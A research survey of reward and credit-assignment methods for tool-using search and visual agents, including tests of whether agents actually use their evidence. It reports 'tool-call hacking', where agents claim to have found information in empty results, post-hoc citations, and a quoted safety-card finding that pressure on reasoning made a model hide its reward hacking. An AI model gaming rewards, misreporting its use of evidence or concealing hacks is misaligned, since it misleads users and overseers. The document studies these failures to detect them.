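A page can be associated with success without having contributed to it. Suppose an agent has already worked out that the answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission and opens the commission's website to confirm it. Other runs that have worked out the answer do the same, while runs that went wrong never open the site. The page gets a high score even though the runs that opened it would have been right anyway. In the first section's terms, the page supports the answer but the agent didn't need it. The test with partial evidence can't detect this, because a page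 that confirms the answer also makes it easy to answer correctly.

Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives two conditions under which comparing recorded runs measures a step's causal effect. First, among runs in the same relevant situation just before the step, those that took it must have had the same prospects as those that did not, apart from the effect of the step itself. Second, both choices must have been possible. Confirming pages violate the first condition because the runs that open them were already doing better. When every run obtains a page, as with page D, there are no runs without it to compare against.

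Zhang also proves that, without such conditions, the records may not even be enough to tell whether a step helps or harms. In a version of the proof for web pages, half the runs open a page, half do not, and all of them succeed. One possibility is that the runs that opened the page needed it to succeed, and that it would have made no difference to the others. Another is that it made no difference to the runs that opened it, and would have misled the others into failing. On average the page helps in the first case and harms in the second, but the records are identical, so more runs of the same kind would not show which case is true.

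Zhang sorts evidence about credit into four tiers. The top tier is for restored runs, which here would continue from the same moment without the page. The bottom tier is for predictive stand-ins, and ICA's page scores belong there unless someone shows that the successful and failed runs are comparable.

A stand-in can still be useful for training, as Zhang accepts. The turns ICA rewards must be better on average, but some mistakes about individual pages are acceptable. Rewarding confirmation isn't obviously bad, since the agents that took shortcuts in CaRR's examples confirmed too little. The risk is greater if the aim is to cut needless calls, because ICA would reward many of the calls that training should remove.

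### ECHO: pruning the context and crediting what remains

Screenshots let a run go on longer before it outgrows the model's context, but a long enough run will still outgrow it. In ECHO, from June 2026, the agent keeps numbered notes on its turns and chooses which to carry forward. Training uses the same choice to determine which turns to credit.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the agent could work with up to 32,000 tokens at a time. When the next tool result would exceed this limit, the agent had to name up to eight earlier turns that it still needed and give a reason for each. The software kept the notes on those turns and on the latest three, and removed the rest from view. This could happen up to five times per run, which allowed runs of up to 192,000 tokens. The removed notes stayed in an archive, so the agent could select them again later.

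When a run's advantage is positive, all turns after the last pruning get credit, and only the last selection determines which earlier turns share in it. When the advantage is negative, the whole run gets zero, because a failed run may have selected useful evidence and then misused it. This protects long searches more than ICA's softer penalty does, but the agent learns nothing directly from its failures.

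ECHO's selections are better evidence of use than citations written after the fact, because a note the agent has dropped can't directly influence the rest of the run. A dropped note may still have had an earlier influence, for example by suggesting a search whose result the agent kept, and ECHO gives no credit for that. Also, a selected note isn't necessarily useful, and ECHO credits the latest three turns automatically.

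The rule also does not distinguish between turns in runs that never fill the context. At the end of training, 42% of runs needed no pruning, and if such a run succeeded, every turn in it got the same positive advantage, as under GRPO.

ECHO's scores on BrowseComp-Plus, given in the first section, come from only 83 test questions. It answered six more correctly than the agent with rolling summaries, which is no more than the sampling error, and twelve more than GRPO, which is about twice the error. With a second model, which has 30 billion parameters, ECHO finished at around 35.0% and GRPO at 22.9%. The agent with rolling summaries fell to 13.3% by step 50 as its runs grew longer.

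ECHO also used fewer turns per run than rolling summaries (45.3 versus 62.5). It doesn't penalize tool calls, so it seems possible to shorten runs by withholding credit from turns the agent didn't keep.

A further test helps to separate the effect of the credit rule from that of the memory. Xie and colleagues trained a version with the same notes and selections but ordinary GRPO credit, then tried all the agents on nine other sets of tasks without more training. These included questions with up to 16 parts, programming tasks and GAIA. The full method averaged 40.2%, the version with ordinary credit 35.6%, rolling summaries 34.8% and GRPO 33.6%. The full method beat the version with ordinary credit on all nine sets, by between 2 and 13 points, with the largest difference on the 16-part questions (36.1% against 22.7%). The credit rule accounts for 4.6 of the 6.6 points gained over GRPO, at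 least in this one set of training runs.

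## EAPO and related methods: charging agents for tool calls

The simplest way to discourage needless tool calls is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every call. This penalizes even the call that found the answer, whereas TRACER's citation-efficiency ratio lowers the reward only for calls that no valid record cites. If a right answer is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per call, a right answer that took 12 calls scores −0.2, while a wrong guess without tools scores 0. The agent then does better by guessing on the questions that need the most searching.

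A smaller charge doesn't fully solve this, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If all eight runs are correct, four with one call and four with two, the one-call runs get an advantage of +1 and the two-call runs get −1, whether the charge is 0.1 or 0.001. Easy questions therefore push the agent strongly towards fewer calls, and it may carry that habit over to hard ones.

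OTC-PO, from 2025, was an early attempt at a better penalty for tool calls. Its reward combines the correctness of the answer with the number of calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) says that OTC-PO compares each run with the fewest calls in any correct run of the same group, so a run isn't penalized for making five calls when the question needs five. But one short, lucky run makes every other correct run in the group look wasteful, and the standard gets stricter as the agent's runs get shorter.

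*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that OTC-PO reduces redundant calls without making answers less accurate. But *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty that depends on problem difficulty, reports that OTC-PO consistently lost accuracy, by 14.2% in one case, when tested with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at most one call per problem. AdaTIR's own penalty cut calls by 44.4% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, or two problems.

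### How EAPO sets the charge

Chen, Tang and colleagues developed Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO) for agents with a search tool and a Python interpreter (*Learning When Not to Act*, June 2026). EAPO penalizes tool calls less on harder questions.

For each question, the agent makes 16 runs, at least two of them without tools. In the runs without tools, the prompt forbids tools and the software refuses to execute any call. Ordinary training gives little information about whether the model could have answered without tools, because agents trained with tools rarely try to.

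The trainer then multiplies each run's reward by a factor:

efficiency = exp(−(calls in this run − fewest calls in any correct run))

factor = difficulty + (1 − difficulty) × efficiency

Difficulty is the share of the 16 runs that are wrong. A right answer loses at most 25% of its reward if 12 runs are wrong, and at most 87.5% if only two are, however many tool calls it took.

Finally, EAPO adjusts each token's advantage according to the probability the model gave that token. In each turn of a correct run, the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities get 1.5 times the usual advantage, which reinforces hesitant reasoning that turned out well. In a wrong run, the same multiplier goes to the 20% with the highest probabilities, to discourage confident reasoning that turned out badly. The weights apply only to runs with tool calls, and not to the text of queries or code.

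The table compares a flat charge of 0.2 per call with EAPO's charge for an invented group of four runs on one question.

| Run | Calls | Answer | Reward, flat charge | Advantage, flat charge | Reward, EAPO | Advantage, EAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | wrong | 0 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.93 |
| B | 2 | wrong | −0.4 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.93 |
| C | 4 | right | 0.2 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.45 |
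| D | 6 | right | −0.2 | −0.45 | 0.57 | +0.42 |

The flat charge ranks the runs C, A, D, B, so training reinforces the wrong guess and discourages a right answer. EAPO ranks both right answers first. If all four runs had been right, EAPO would have been stricter than the flat charge. Run B would have kept only 0.14 of its reward and received an advantage of −0.37, compared with +0.45 under the flat charge.

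EAPO's penalty for tool calls works badly on questions the model can only sometimes answer from memory. Suppose that 14 of 16 runs search once and are all correct, while the other two use no tools and only one is correct. Difficulty is then 0.06 and the fewest calls in a correct run is zero, so each run with a search gets a reward of 0.41. The two runs without tools average 0.50. The reward therefore favors answering from memory, even though searching raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. The formula also applies to the −1 penalty for faulty formatting, so a badly formatted run can reduce its penalty by making more calls. Chen and colleagues don't discuss either case.

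### What EAPO gained

Chen and colleagues tested EAPO on five sets of mathematics problems and four sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They report that average performance rose over GRPO by 10.45%, 7.27% and 9.69% for the three models. These are relative gains. Recomputing the averages from the published scores gives gains of 4.7, 3.9 and 4.8 points:

| Model | Score, GRPO | Score, EAPO | Calls, GRPO | Calls, EAPO | Change in calls |
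| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.9 | 49.6 | 1.76 | 1.44 | −18.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2 | 58.2 | 1.81 | 1.48 | −18.33% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.1 | 53.8 | 1.97 | 1.49 | −24.59% |

Two of the nine benchmarks have only 30 problems each. For the Llama model, seven more correct answers on those two account for 2.6 of the 4.8 points.

Most of the reduction in tool calls came from search questions. With the 7-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per search question but rose slightly on mathematics, from 0.96 to 0.99. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the untrained model solved 90.2% without tools, while the EAPO agent solved 92.0% and still made 1.01 calls per problem. The penalty for tool calls should have the most effect on these problems, so it's doubtful that the agent learned when not to call. One possible reason is that the runs without tools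 used a prompt that forbade them, so the agent may have learned to answer directly only when told to.

The saving also looks larger against GRPO than it would against some other baselines. Reinforce++, which also has no penalty for tool calls, made 2.03 calls per search question with the same 7-billion-parameter model, slightly fewer than EAPO, although its answers were worse. The experiments don't include OTC-PO or any other method with a flat penalty, so they don't show that EAPO's gains came from adjusting for difficulty.

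Chen and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed. HotpotQA is one of the search benchmarks, and MATH is a set of competition problems. F1 again measures word overlap.

| Version | HotpotQA, F1 | HotpotQA, calls | MATH, accuracy | MATH, calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 54.4 | 2.62 | 86.0% | 0.97 |
| EAPO | 54.1 | 1.99 | 90.0% | 1.03 |
| Without fine-tuning first | 32.7 | 2.03 | 75.4% | 1.12 |
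| Without the charge | 51.2 | 3.49 | 87.6% | 1.06 |
| Without confidence weights | 51.4 | 1.48 | 86.6% | 0.99 |

Charging for tool calls reduced calls on HotpotQA by 43% and raised F1 by 2.9 points. The confidence weights raised F1 by a similar amount but also increased the number of calls. On MATH, EAPO without the weights scored about the same as GRPO, so most of EAPO's gain there seems to depend on the weights, which are unrelated to the charge. No tested version leaves out only the runs without tools, so their contribution is unknown, even though they are the most original part of the method.

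### A budget fixed before training

Like OTC-PO, EAPO compares the number of tool calls in a run with the fewest in any correct run, so its standard can also drift downwards. When Ye and colleagues put similar pressure on a 27-billion-parameter model through a conventional efficiency reward, it moved towards making no calls at all.

Their own method, CARE-PO, sets a budget for each question before training. A judge model takes a successful run, reduces it to the essential steps, and lists the evidence those steps must find. The cost of a new run is then:

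cost = calls / budget + share of the required evidence that the run never found

Each repeated call counts twice. An extra call uses a third of the budget on a question that needs three calls and a tenth on one that needs ten. A run without calls finds no evidence, so its penalty is 1, the same as for a run that found everything and used its whole budget. A right answer earns a reward between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the penalty, and a wrong one always earns less. To further reduce the risk of collapse, the trainer adds a known successful run to every group.

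The trained agent has a low-effort and a high-effort setting. Across three model sizes on GAIA, five of the six combinations of size and setting had higher success rates than the untrained model and made fewer tool calls. The sixth matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, however, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both settings.

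### Rewards that changed the number of calls for the wrong reason

A trainer can score each tool call individually instead of penalizing them all. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 judge whether each call in 10,000 runs was necessary and well made. They then trained a small model to predict these judgements and used its scores as rewards.

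With GRPO's usual normalisation, the agent learned to favour making fewer calls over making effective ones. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes, so comparing all the calls in a group with one another penalises late calls and teaches the agent to stop early. Ma and colleagues fixed this by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. With the fix, average accuracy rose from 41.18% to 42.47%, and the average number of calls per question rose from 2.36 to 2.72.

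Accuracy also depended on the choice of score. In a test with PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 32.75% with an outcome reward alone. When Ma and colleagues added a score for well-made calls but ignored necessity, the agent made almost four calls per question and accuracy fell to 31.07%. With a score for necessity alone, accuracy was 32.29%. Only the combination of the two scores raised accuracy, to 34.93% with 2.75 calls per question.

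Bonuses for calling tools cause the opposite problem. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained an agent that can zoom in on parts of a photograph to answer questions about spatial relations. With a reward for right answers only, the share of runs that used the zoom fell from about 20% to 2%, and accuracy reached 59.2%. With an added bonus for right answers that involved a zoom, every run used the tool, but accuracy was only 59.9%. Midway through training, the agent with the bonus zoomed about three times as often as the one without it, but its views for the same question overlapped just as much, so it was mostly looking at the same places again.

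An agent that could not zoom at any point in training reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that early tool use helps the model learn, even if the finished agent rarely needs the tool. Results from the best agent support this view. With an added incentive to keep its outputs varied, it reached 62.9% while using the zoom in about 3% of runs by the end of training. The same incentive didn't help when the tool was unavailable. A penalty that removes tool calls early in training might therefore lower final accuracy, though nobody has tested this directly.

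### ToolVision: measuring the need in advance

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, pay a bonus for tool use only on questions where tools seem to help. They train an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that can crop images, recognise text, and detect or count objects. Before reinforcement learning, they sort the questions as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model answers each question 16 times without tools. Questions it gets right at most eight times are candidates for a bonus.
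2. The model makes eight more runs on each candidate, with tools available but optional.
3. If at least two runs are right with a tool and at most one is right without, the bonus is 0.5. If exactly one run is right with a tool, the bonus is 0.2.
4. Questions that the model got right 9 to 15 times in the first step join the training set with no bonus.

During training, a run receives the bonus for its question if it gives the right answer, uses a tool and causes no tool errors. Each tool call after the sixth incurs a penalty of 0.05.

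Mao and colleagues compared this with a bonus of 0.2 on every question. The uniform bonus did worse on all nine benchmarks. The model's average accuracy on the eight that measure it was 70.1% before reinforcement learning, 70.5% with the uniform bonus and 77.6% with ToolVision's bonus. The average bonus per training question was almost the same (0.20 and 0.22), so the gain probably comes from how ToolVision distributes the bonus across questions. This is good evidence for measuring need question by question. With no bonus, tool calls fell to zero.

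The sorting rule is still crude because it uses counts of right answers rather than success rates. If the model gets a question right in eight of 16 runs without tools but only two of eight with them, the question can still receive the full bonus, even though tools seem to have lowered the model's success rate. Mao and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, since the model has not yet been rewarded for calling tools and should answer directly when it can. The measurements are also taken before training, and some questions may stop needing a tool as the model improves.

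### ToolGate: filtering calls at run time

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter between the agent and its tools without training the agent. When the agent proposes a call, a small classifier reads the text of the run so far and the proposed call, then either lets the call through or returns a fixed message saying that the call was skipped.

To train the classifier, Liu and colleagues asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each call. Over 15,782 calls on five visual benchmarks, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one, 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 78.3% did not affect whether the answer was right. The classifier learns to allow calls like those that corrected a wrong answer, provided that the agent's final answer was also right.

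| Agent | Calls per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 billion parameters, no filter | 2.73 | 70.83% |
| Filter trained on the same benchmark families | 1.02 | 72.48% |
| Filter trained on other data | 1.00 | 71.15% |
| 235 billion parameters, no filter | 1.34 | 75.22% |
| Filter trained on other data | 0.20 | 75.30% |

The gain of 1.65 points comes from a filter trained on runs from the same families of benchmarks. The filters trained on other data are a fairer test. They produced large savings with little change in average accuracy, but the larger agent lost 1.4 and 1.2 points on the two sets of high-resolution images.

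Asking the agent to use tools sparingly worked much less well. Calls fell only to 2.40, and accuracy fell to 69.8%. When the agent had to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls and accuracy fell to 60.0%. A much simpler filter, based only on which tool the agent tried to call, reached 72.14% accuracy with 1.34 calls. Much of the waste therefore came from particular tools that rarely helped.

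ToolGate's training labels don't account for delayed benefits. If one call finds an object and the next reads the text on it, the answer may change only after the second call, in which case the classifier learns to block the first.

### What a call count misses

Ye and colleagues used a judge model to examine 221 GAIA runs by two untrained models. By its assessment, 68.0% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Calls that returned nothing new were the most common waste but did the least harm. Wrong answers were more closely associated with repeated calls and with useful clues that the agent found but never followed up. Counting calls doesn't distinguish repeats from other calls or detect ignored clues.

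An unchanged answer also doesn't mean that the agent ignored the result. Many of the 78.3% of calls in Liu and colleagues' test may have confirmed the answer the agent already had, and a different result might have changed that answer.

An agent that is penalized for tool calls may still make calls whose results it doesn't use. Suppose two agents each run one search and find the same page. One takes the right answer from the page, while the other gives the same answer from memory. OTC-PO, EAPO and CARE-PO would all reward them equally.

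## Proof-of-Use: checking whether the agent reacts when its evidence is changed

An agent should react when someone changes its search results, but it may not if it is answering from memory. In *PoU* (Proof-of-Use), Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) build this test into a search agent's training. The agent judges whether each tool result is helpful before it continues. The trainer replaces a result that the agent judged helpful with unrelated text, and rewards the agent if its confidence in that judgement drops.

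### Tool-call hacking

Ma and colleagues use the term tool-call hacking for an agent that earns reward by making correctly formatted tool calls while its reasoning doesn't depend on the results. They describe two symptoms. The agent may settle on one tool and neglect the others, or it may call a tool and then reason as if the result contained what it was looking for. They blame outcome rewards. Once a tool has brought some reward early in training, the agent learns to keep calling it, and no signal for individual steps encourages it to try the others.

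Proof-of-Use draws its evidence for the first symptom from DeepResearcher, a web-search agent rewarded only for its format and final answer. The researchers retrained the agent with one more source, a knowledge graph that returns short summaries of facts about an entity, and counted its tool calls on 1,000 test questions.

| Agent | Web search | Knowledge graph | Page reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
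| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | not available | 11.6% |
| DeepResearcher, retrained with the graph | 94.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| PoU | 51.8% | 27.5% | 20.7% |

The retrained agent clearly neglected two of its three tools. But the original agent already sent 88.4% of its calls to web search, and search snippets may have been enough for many of the questions. The counts also don't show whether the agent read the snippets, and even an agent that calls all three tools can ignore their results.

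### The protocol and its rewards

Every passage that a tool returns has an identifier. From its second step onward, the agent must start its reasoning with a verdict on the latest result (helpful or not) and the identifiers of the passages it relies on. If the verdict is "not helpful", it must cite nothing. The trainer then computes three rewards:

1. Citation validity: a step earns +1 if the verdict and citations have the right format, agree with each other, and use only identifiers that exist. Otherwise it earns −1. The run gets the average over its steps.
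2. Sensitivity to evidence: the trainer picks one step at random, changes the text of the tool result, and measures how far the agent's confidence in a "helpful" verdict moves in the expected direction.
3. Answer support: a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the answer reasonably follows from all the cited passages, and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

The direction of the sensitivity reward depends on the agent's verdict. If the agent called the result helpful, the trainer replaces the cited passages with text on another topic:

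sensitivity reward = confidence with the original text − confidence with the replacement

If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. The reward is 0 if confidence stays at 0.9 and negative if it rises. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the trainer instead replaces one of the returned passages with an invented snippet that seems relevant to the query, and rewards the agent for a rise in confidence.

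In the first version of the paper, the trainer averages two scores, answer support and the answer's word overlap with the reference (F1), then averages the result with the other two rewards. A run with a serious format error gets −1. The table applies these rules to four invented runs.

| Run | Citation validity | Sensitivity | Answer support | F1 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: right, with good evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
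| B: right, with irrelevant citations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C: wrong, but the cited pages support it | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| D: right, without any tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

Run C gets a higher reward than run B even though run C's answer is wrong. TRACER, which multiplies its terms, would give both runs zero. The revised version of PoU reduces this problem by shifting the reward towards answer correctness during training. The agent can then learn to handle evidence before correctness dominates the reward, but the shift also weakens the pressure to respond to evidence late in training, when an outcome reward could bring back the old behaviour.

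PoU combines everything into one reward per run and trains with GRPO, so it doesn't identify which searches were useful. Its training update also includes the passages the agent cited, whereas tool results are usually masked. Ma and colleagues hope this will tie the agent's reasoning more closely to its evidence. It could have the opposite effect, because a model that learns to reproduce a passage may later answer from memory without reading it. Jin and colleagues found that training on all the retrieved text lowered accuracy considerably, and Ma and colleagues don't test their choice separately in the first version of PoU.

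### What an agent can earn without using the evidence

The citation reward checks only that the identifiers exist. In the photograph example, an agent could label a page about the wrong manufacturer as helpful, cite it, and get +1. It could also label every result as unhelpful, cite nothing, and get +1 for every step, though it would then lose the reward for answer support.

The sensitivity reward is harder to earn, but the replacement text is about another topic, so the agent only has to notice that the topic has changed. A better test would change the year on the page but leave the correct manufacturer in place. The formula also favours extreme confidence. An agent that is 60% sure a result will help can earn at most 0.6 from the test, even if its doubt is reasonable.

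A more basic limitation is that the trainer measures the agent's stated verdict and doesn't let the run continue with the changed text. In one case from the first section, the agent already knows the year but searches anyway and cites a page with the right date. When the trainer replaces the page with text about gardening, the agent's confidence in the page drops sharply. This run earns 0.90, the same as run A, although the search had no effect on the answer. PoU therefore tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the observation, but not whether its answer does.

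Letting the agent finish the run with the changed page would test whether the answer changes, but it takes more compute because the agent has to generate the rest of the run again. Even the test without this step takes enough compute that Ma and colleagues apply it to only one step per run in their main experiments.

The reverse test has a different fault because its invented snippet doesn't have to be true. An agent can earn a reward close to 1 by believing the snippet, while one that suspects a fabrication earns about 0. Some test of this kind is useful, because it discourages the agent from dismissing everything it finds. The verdict is also about whether the snippet is helpful, and an agent often can't tell from a snippet alone whether it is true. But both training sets mark the passages that support each answer, so the trainer could have inserted one of those instead.

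*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) explains why this matters outside training, using the example of an agent that has to find the store with the highest revenue. A tool may run without an error and return a plausible amount that belongs to a different store. Checking that the amount is within a normal range won't reveal the mistake, so the agent needs evidence that connects the amount to the right store. PoU's reverse test rewards the agent for accepting a result because it looks relevant, which is the wrong habit for such cases.

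### Results on seven question sets

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-5 runs that followed the protocol, then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki), which both require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They tested it on 512 questions from each of these two sets and four others, and on all 125 questions in Bamboogle.

In the revised version, PoU's F1 on 2Wiki was 68.3, compared with 61.2 for the retrained DeepResearcher. The gap is more than twice the likely sampling error. On HotpotQA, PoU scored 54.9, slightly below the 55.9 of Search-R1, which learned from an outcome reward alone. The first version reported somewhat different scores for PoU:

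| Question set | Search-R1 | DeepResearcher | PoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 55.9 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| 2Wiki | 44.6 | 59.7 | 67.8 |
| Natural Questions | 45.4 | 39.6 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 71.9 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.7 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| Bamboogle | 56.5 | 71.0 | 69.5 |
| PopQA | 43.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |

PoU leads DeepResearcher by an average of 3.0 points. When a judge model grades the answers, the average lead is 5.2 points and PoU is ahead on all seven sets. These results are fair evidence that the whole recipe produces a better agent, but weaker evidence that the agent makes better use of what it reads.

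PoU's largest gains over DeepResearcher are on 2Wiki and PopQA. Both datasets draw on Wikidata, a public database of facts that PoU's knowledge graph tool also uses, so learning to call that tool may explain much of these gains. PoU also learned from GPT-5's runs before reinforcement learning, so those examples may have contributed to its lead along with the rewards.

Tests that remove or change parts of the reward are more informative about the method itself. Training became more stable and reached a higher final score when Ma and colleagues applied the sensitivity test to two steps per run. Without the reward for answer support, training collapsed in its later stages. Both results suggest that the evidence rewards help the agent learn, but neither measures how much the agent's answers depend on its evidence.

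Ma and colleagues also gave the agents a new tool that searches biomedical papers. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, PoU scored 45.6, compared with 38.9 for DeepResearcher and 37.1 for the version retrained with the knowledge graph. On a second biomedical set, PoU scored 48.7 and the other two scored about 42. PoU had never used this tool, but the runs it imitated during fine-tuning included simulated calls to a local search tool, so the type of tool wasn't entirely new to it.

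The revised version adds a test in which some of the tools are irrelevant to the questions. DeepResearcher's mix of tool calls hardly changed, whereas PoU's varied with the task and the available tools. This is better evidence of sensible tool choice than the 94.6% figure, because it shows the agent reacting to a change. However, the agent may have reacted to the tool descriptions in its prompt rather than to the tools' results.

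### When the evidence is missing

Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's result with the single word "content" to expose tool-call hacking directly. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. PoU called the result unhelpful, cited nothing and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues say this contrast was consistent across questions, but they show only one example and give no rate. The protocol also requires PoU to write a verdict at this point, so fine-tuning on GPT-5's runs may have been enough to teach it this response.

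*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports how often three coding agents acted on tasks where they should act only if certain records allow it. When one decisive record was made unavailable, in 43 cases, the agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the affected tool, although some may have done so only after acting. In 22 cases where the record instead contradicted the action, the rate of action fell further, by 54.5 to 70.0 points. Agents evidently react to changed evidence, but often not enough, and estimating how often takes more than a single example.

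Missing evidence also seems harder for agents to handle than other faults. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-calling agents, average success was 0.979 under normal conditions and 0.930 when the tools had unfamiliar names. It fell to 0.142 when the tools' results lacked the evidence the agents needed.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites Roh and Han's study of tool-call logs, which found that search agents often answered without opening the passages they had retrieved. A rule in the surrounding software that rejected such answers raised accuracy. The rule is much simpler than PoU and needs no training, but it can only make the agent open a passage, not make the answer depend on it.

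### Citations attached after the answer

The same doubt applies to any AI system that cites its sources. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of retrieved passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model that knows the answer may write it first and then look for a matching passage, which they call post-rationalization.

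They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering with citations. They took a few words from one of its cited statements, added them to another document, and ran the model again. Adding words such as "Emperor penguin" without any facts about penguins shouldn't make the model cite a document. But when the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

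Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted no words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. They then added four words from the model's answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

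They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to a relevant passage it had not previously cited for the claim.

| Question set | Before search training | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
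| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Across the first three sets, which use Wikipedia, the original model moved about 13% of its citations. None of the agents did reliably better. R-Search did worse on all four sets, though only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. One would expect these results from a reward that ignores citations.

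The experiment has two important limits. Khan and Bhuyan gave each model five fixed passages, so the agents couldn't search as they had in training and may have behaved differently. Also, once the cartoon summary contains the claim's words, citing it is arguably a fair response to an instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that wording can determine which passage a model cites, but not that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger but cited the wrong passage.

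Wallat and colleagues suggest another test, which would help show where the answer came from. If the relevant information in a cited document changes, a faithful model should change its statement or rely on something else. PoU similarly replaces cited text, but it measures the verdict on the document rather than the statement.

### Training what the agent states

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their test to training and penalizing an agent whenever its citation follows the planted words. The penalty would take little computation, since a program can apply it without a judge model. But the planted words always come at the end of a passage, so an agent might learn to distrust odd endings and otherwise cite as before. Varying their position would make this harder. Even then, because the penalty would act on the citation, the agent could learn to cite more carefully without changing how it reaches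 its answers.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon about a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts) in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

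In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably made the model stop mentioning it. This finding applies only partly to rewards on stated evidence. In Google's run, the model could escape the pressure by not mentioning its hacks. An agent can't earn PoU's sensitivity reward with silence or a fixed phrase, because its verdict has to change with the text. It must therefore read at least enough to recognise the topic. The reward for citation validity is much closer to Google's case, since an agent can earn it in full by writing the right words.

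Under both PoU and the pressure in Google's run, what a model writes can still differ from what it does. PoU reduces this mismatch by rewarding answers that are supported by the passages they cite, but an agent can still earn the reward by finding a suitable passage for an answer it already had.

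## Audits of visual agents: do they use what they look at?

PoU swaps a search result but measures only the agent's next verdict. Researchers who study agents that zoom into images swap the evidence, let the agent finish, and check whether its final answer changes.

These agents answer questions about small details in large pictures, a practice known as "thinking with images". The agent writes some reasoning and the coordinates of a rectangle. The surrounding software crops and enlarges that part of the picture and returns it, and the agent then zooms again or answers. Some agents write Python code to do the cropping.

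A web page is hard to replace fairly, because an unrelated page also differs in length and style. A crop contains only pixels from the original image, so a random crop of the same size from that image is a matched replacement. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) makes this point and uses such swaps in training.

### Replacing every crop

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) describes CauAudit, an audit of six open agents. The researchers ran each agent with its tools, then with a prompt that offered none. In a third set of runs, the agent could zoom as usual but always got back a random crop. It saw each crop before deciding what to do next, so it could notice a problem and try again, up to a limit of 12 calls.

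The table gives accuracy on V*, a benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details.

| Agent | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the limit with random crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
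| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |

DeepEyes did just as well with random crops, since the 0.5-point difference amounts to one question. On four other benchmarks, using random crops changed its accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.3 points, and having tools never raised its score. On a V* question about what a glove is made of, DeepEyes received random coloured noise in place of its crop, but wrote that the glove had a "smooth, pliable texture" and answered "rubber". Thyme's steady score is weaker evidence that it ignores tool outputs, because it made only about one call per ten questions.

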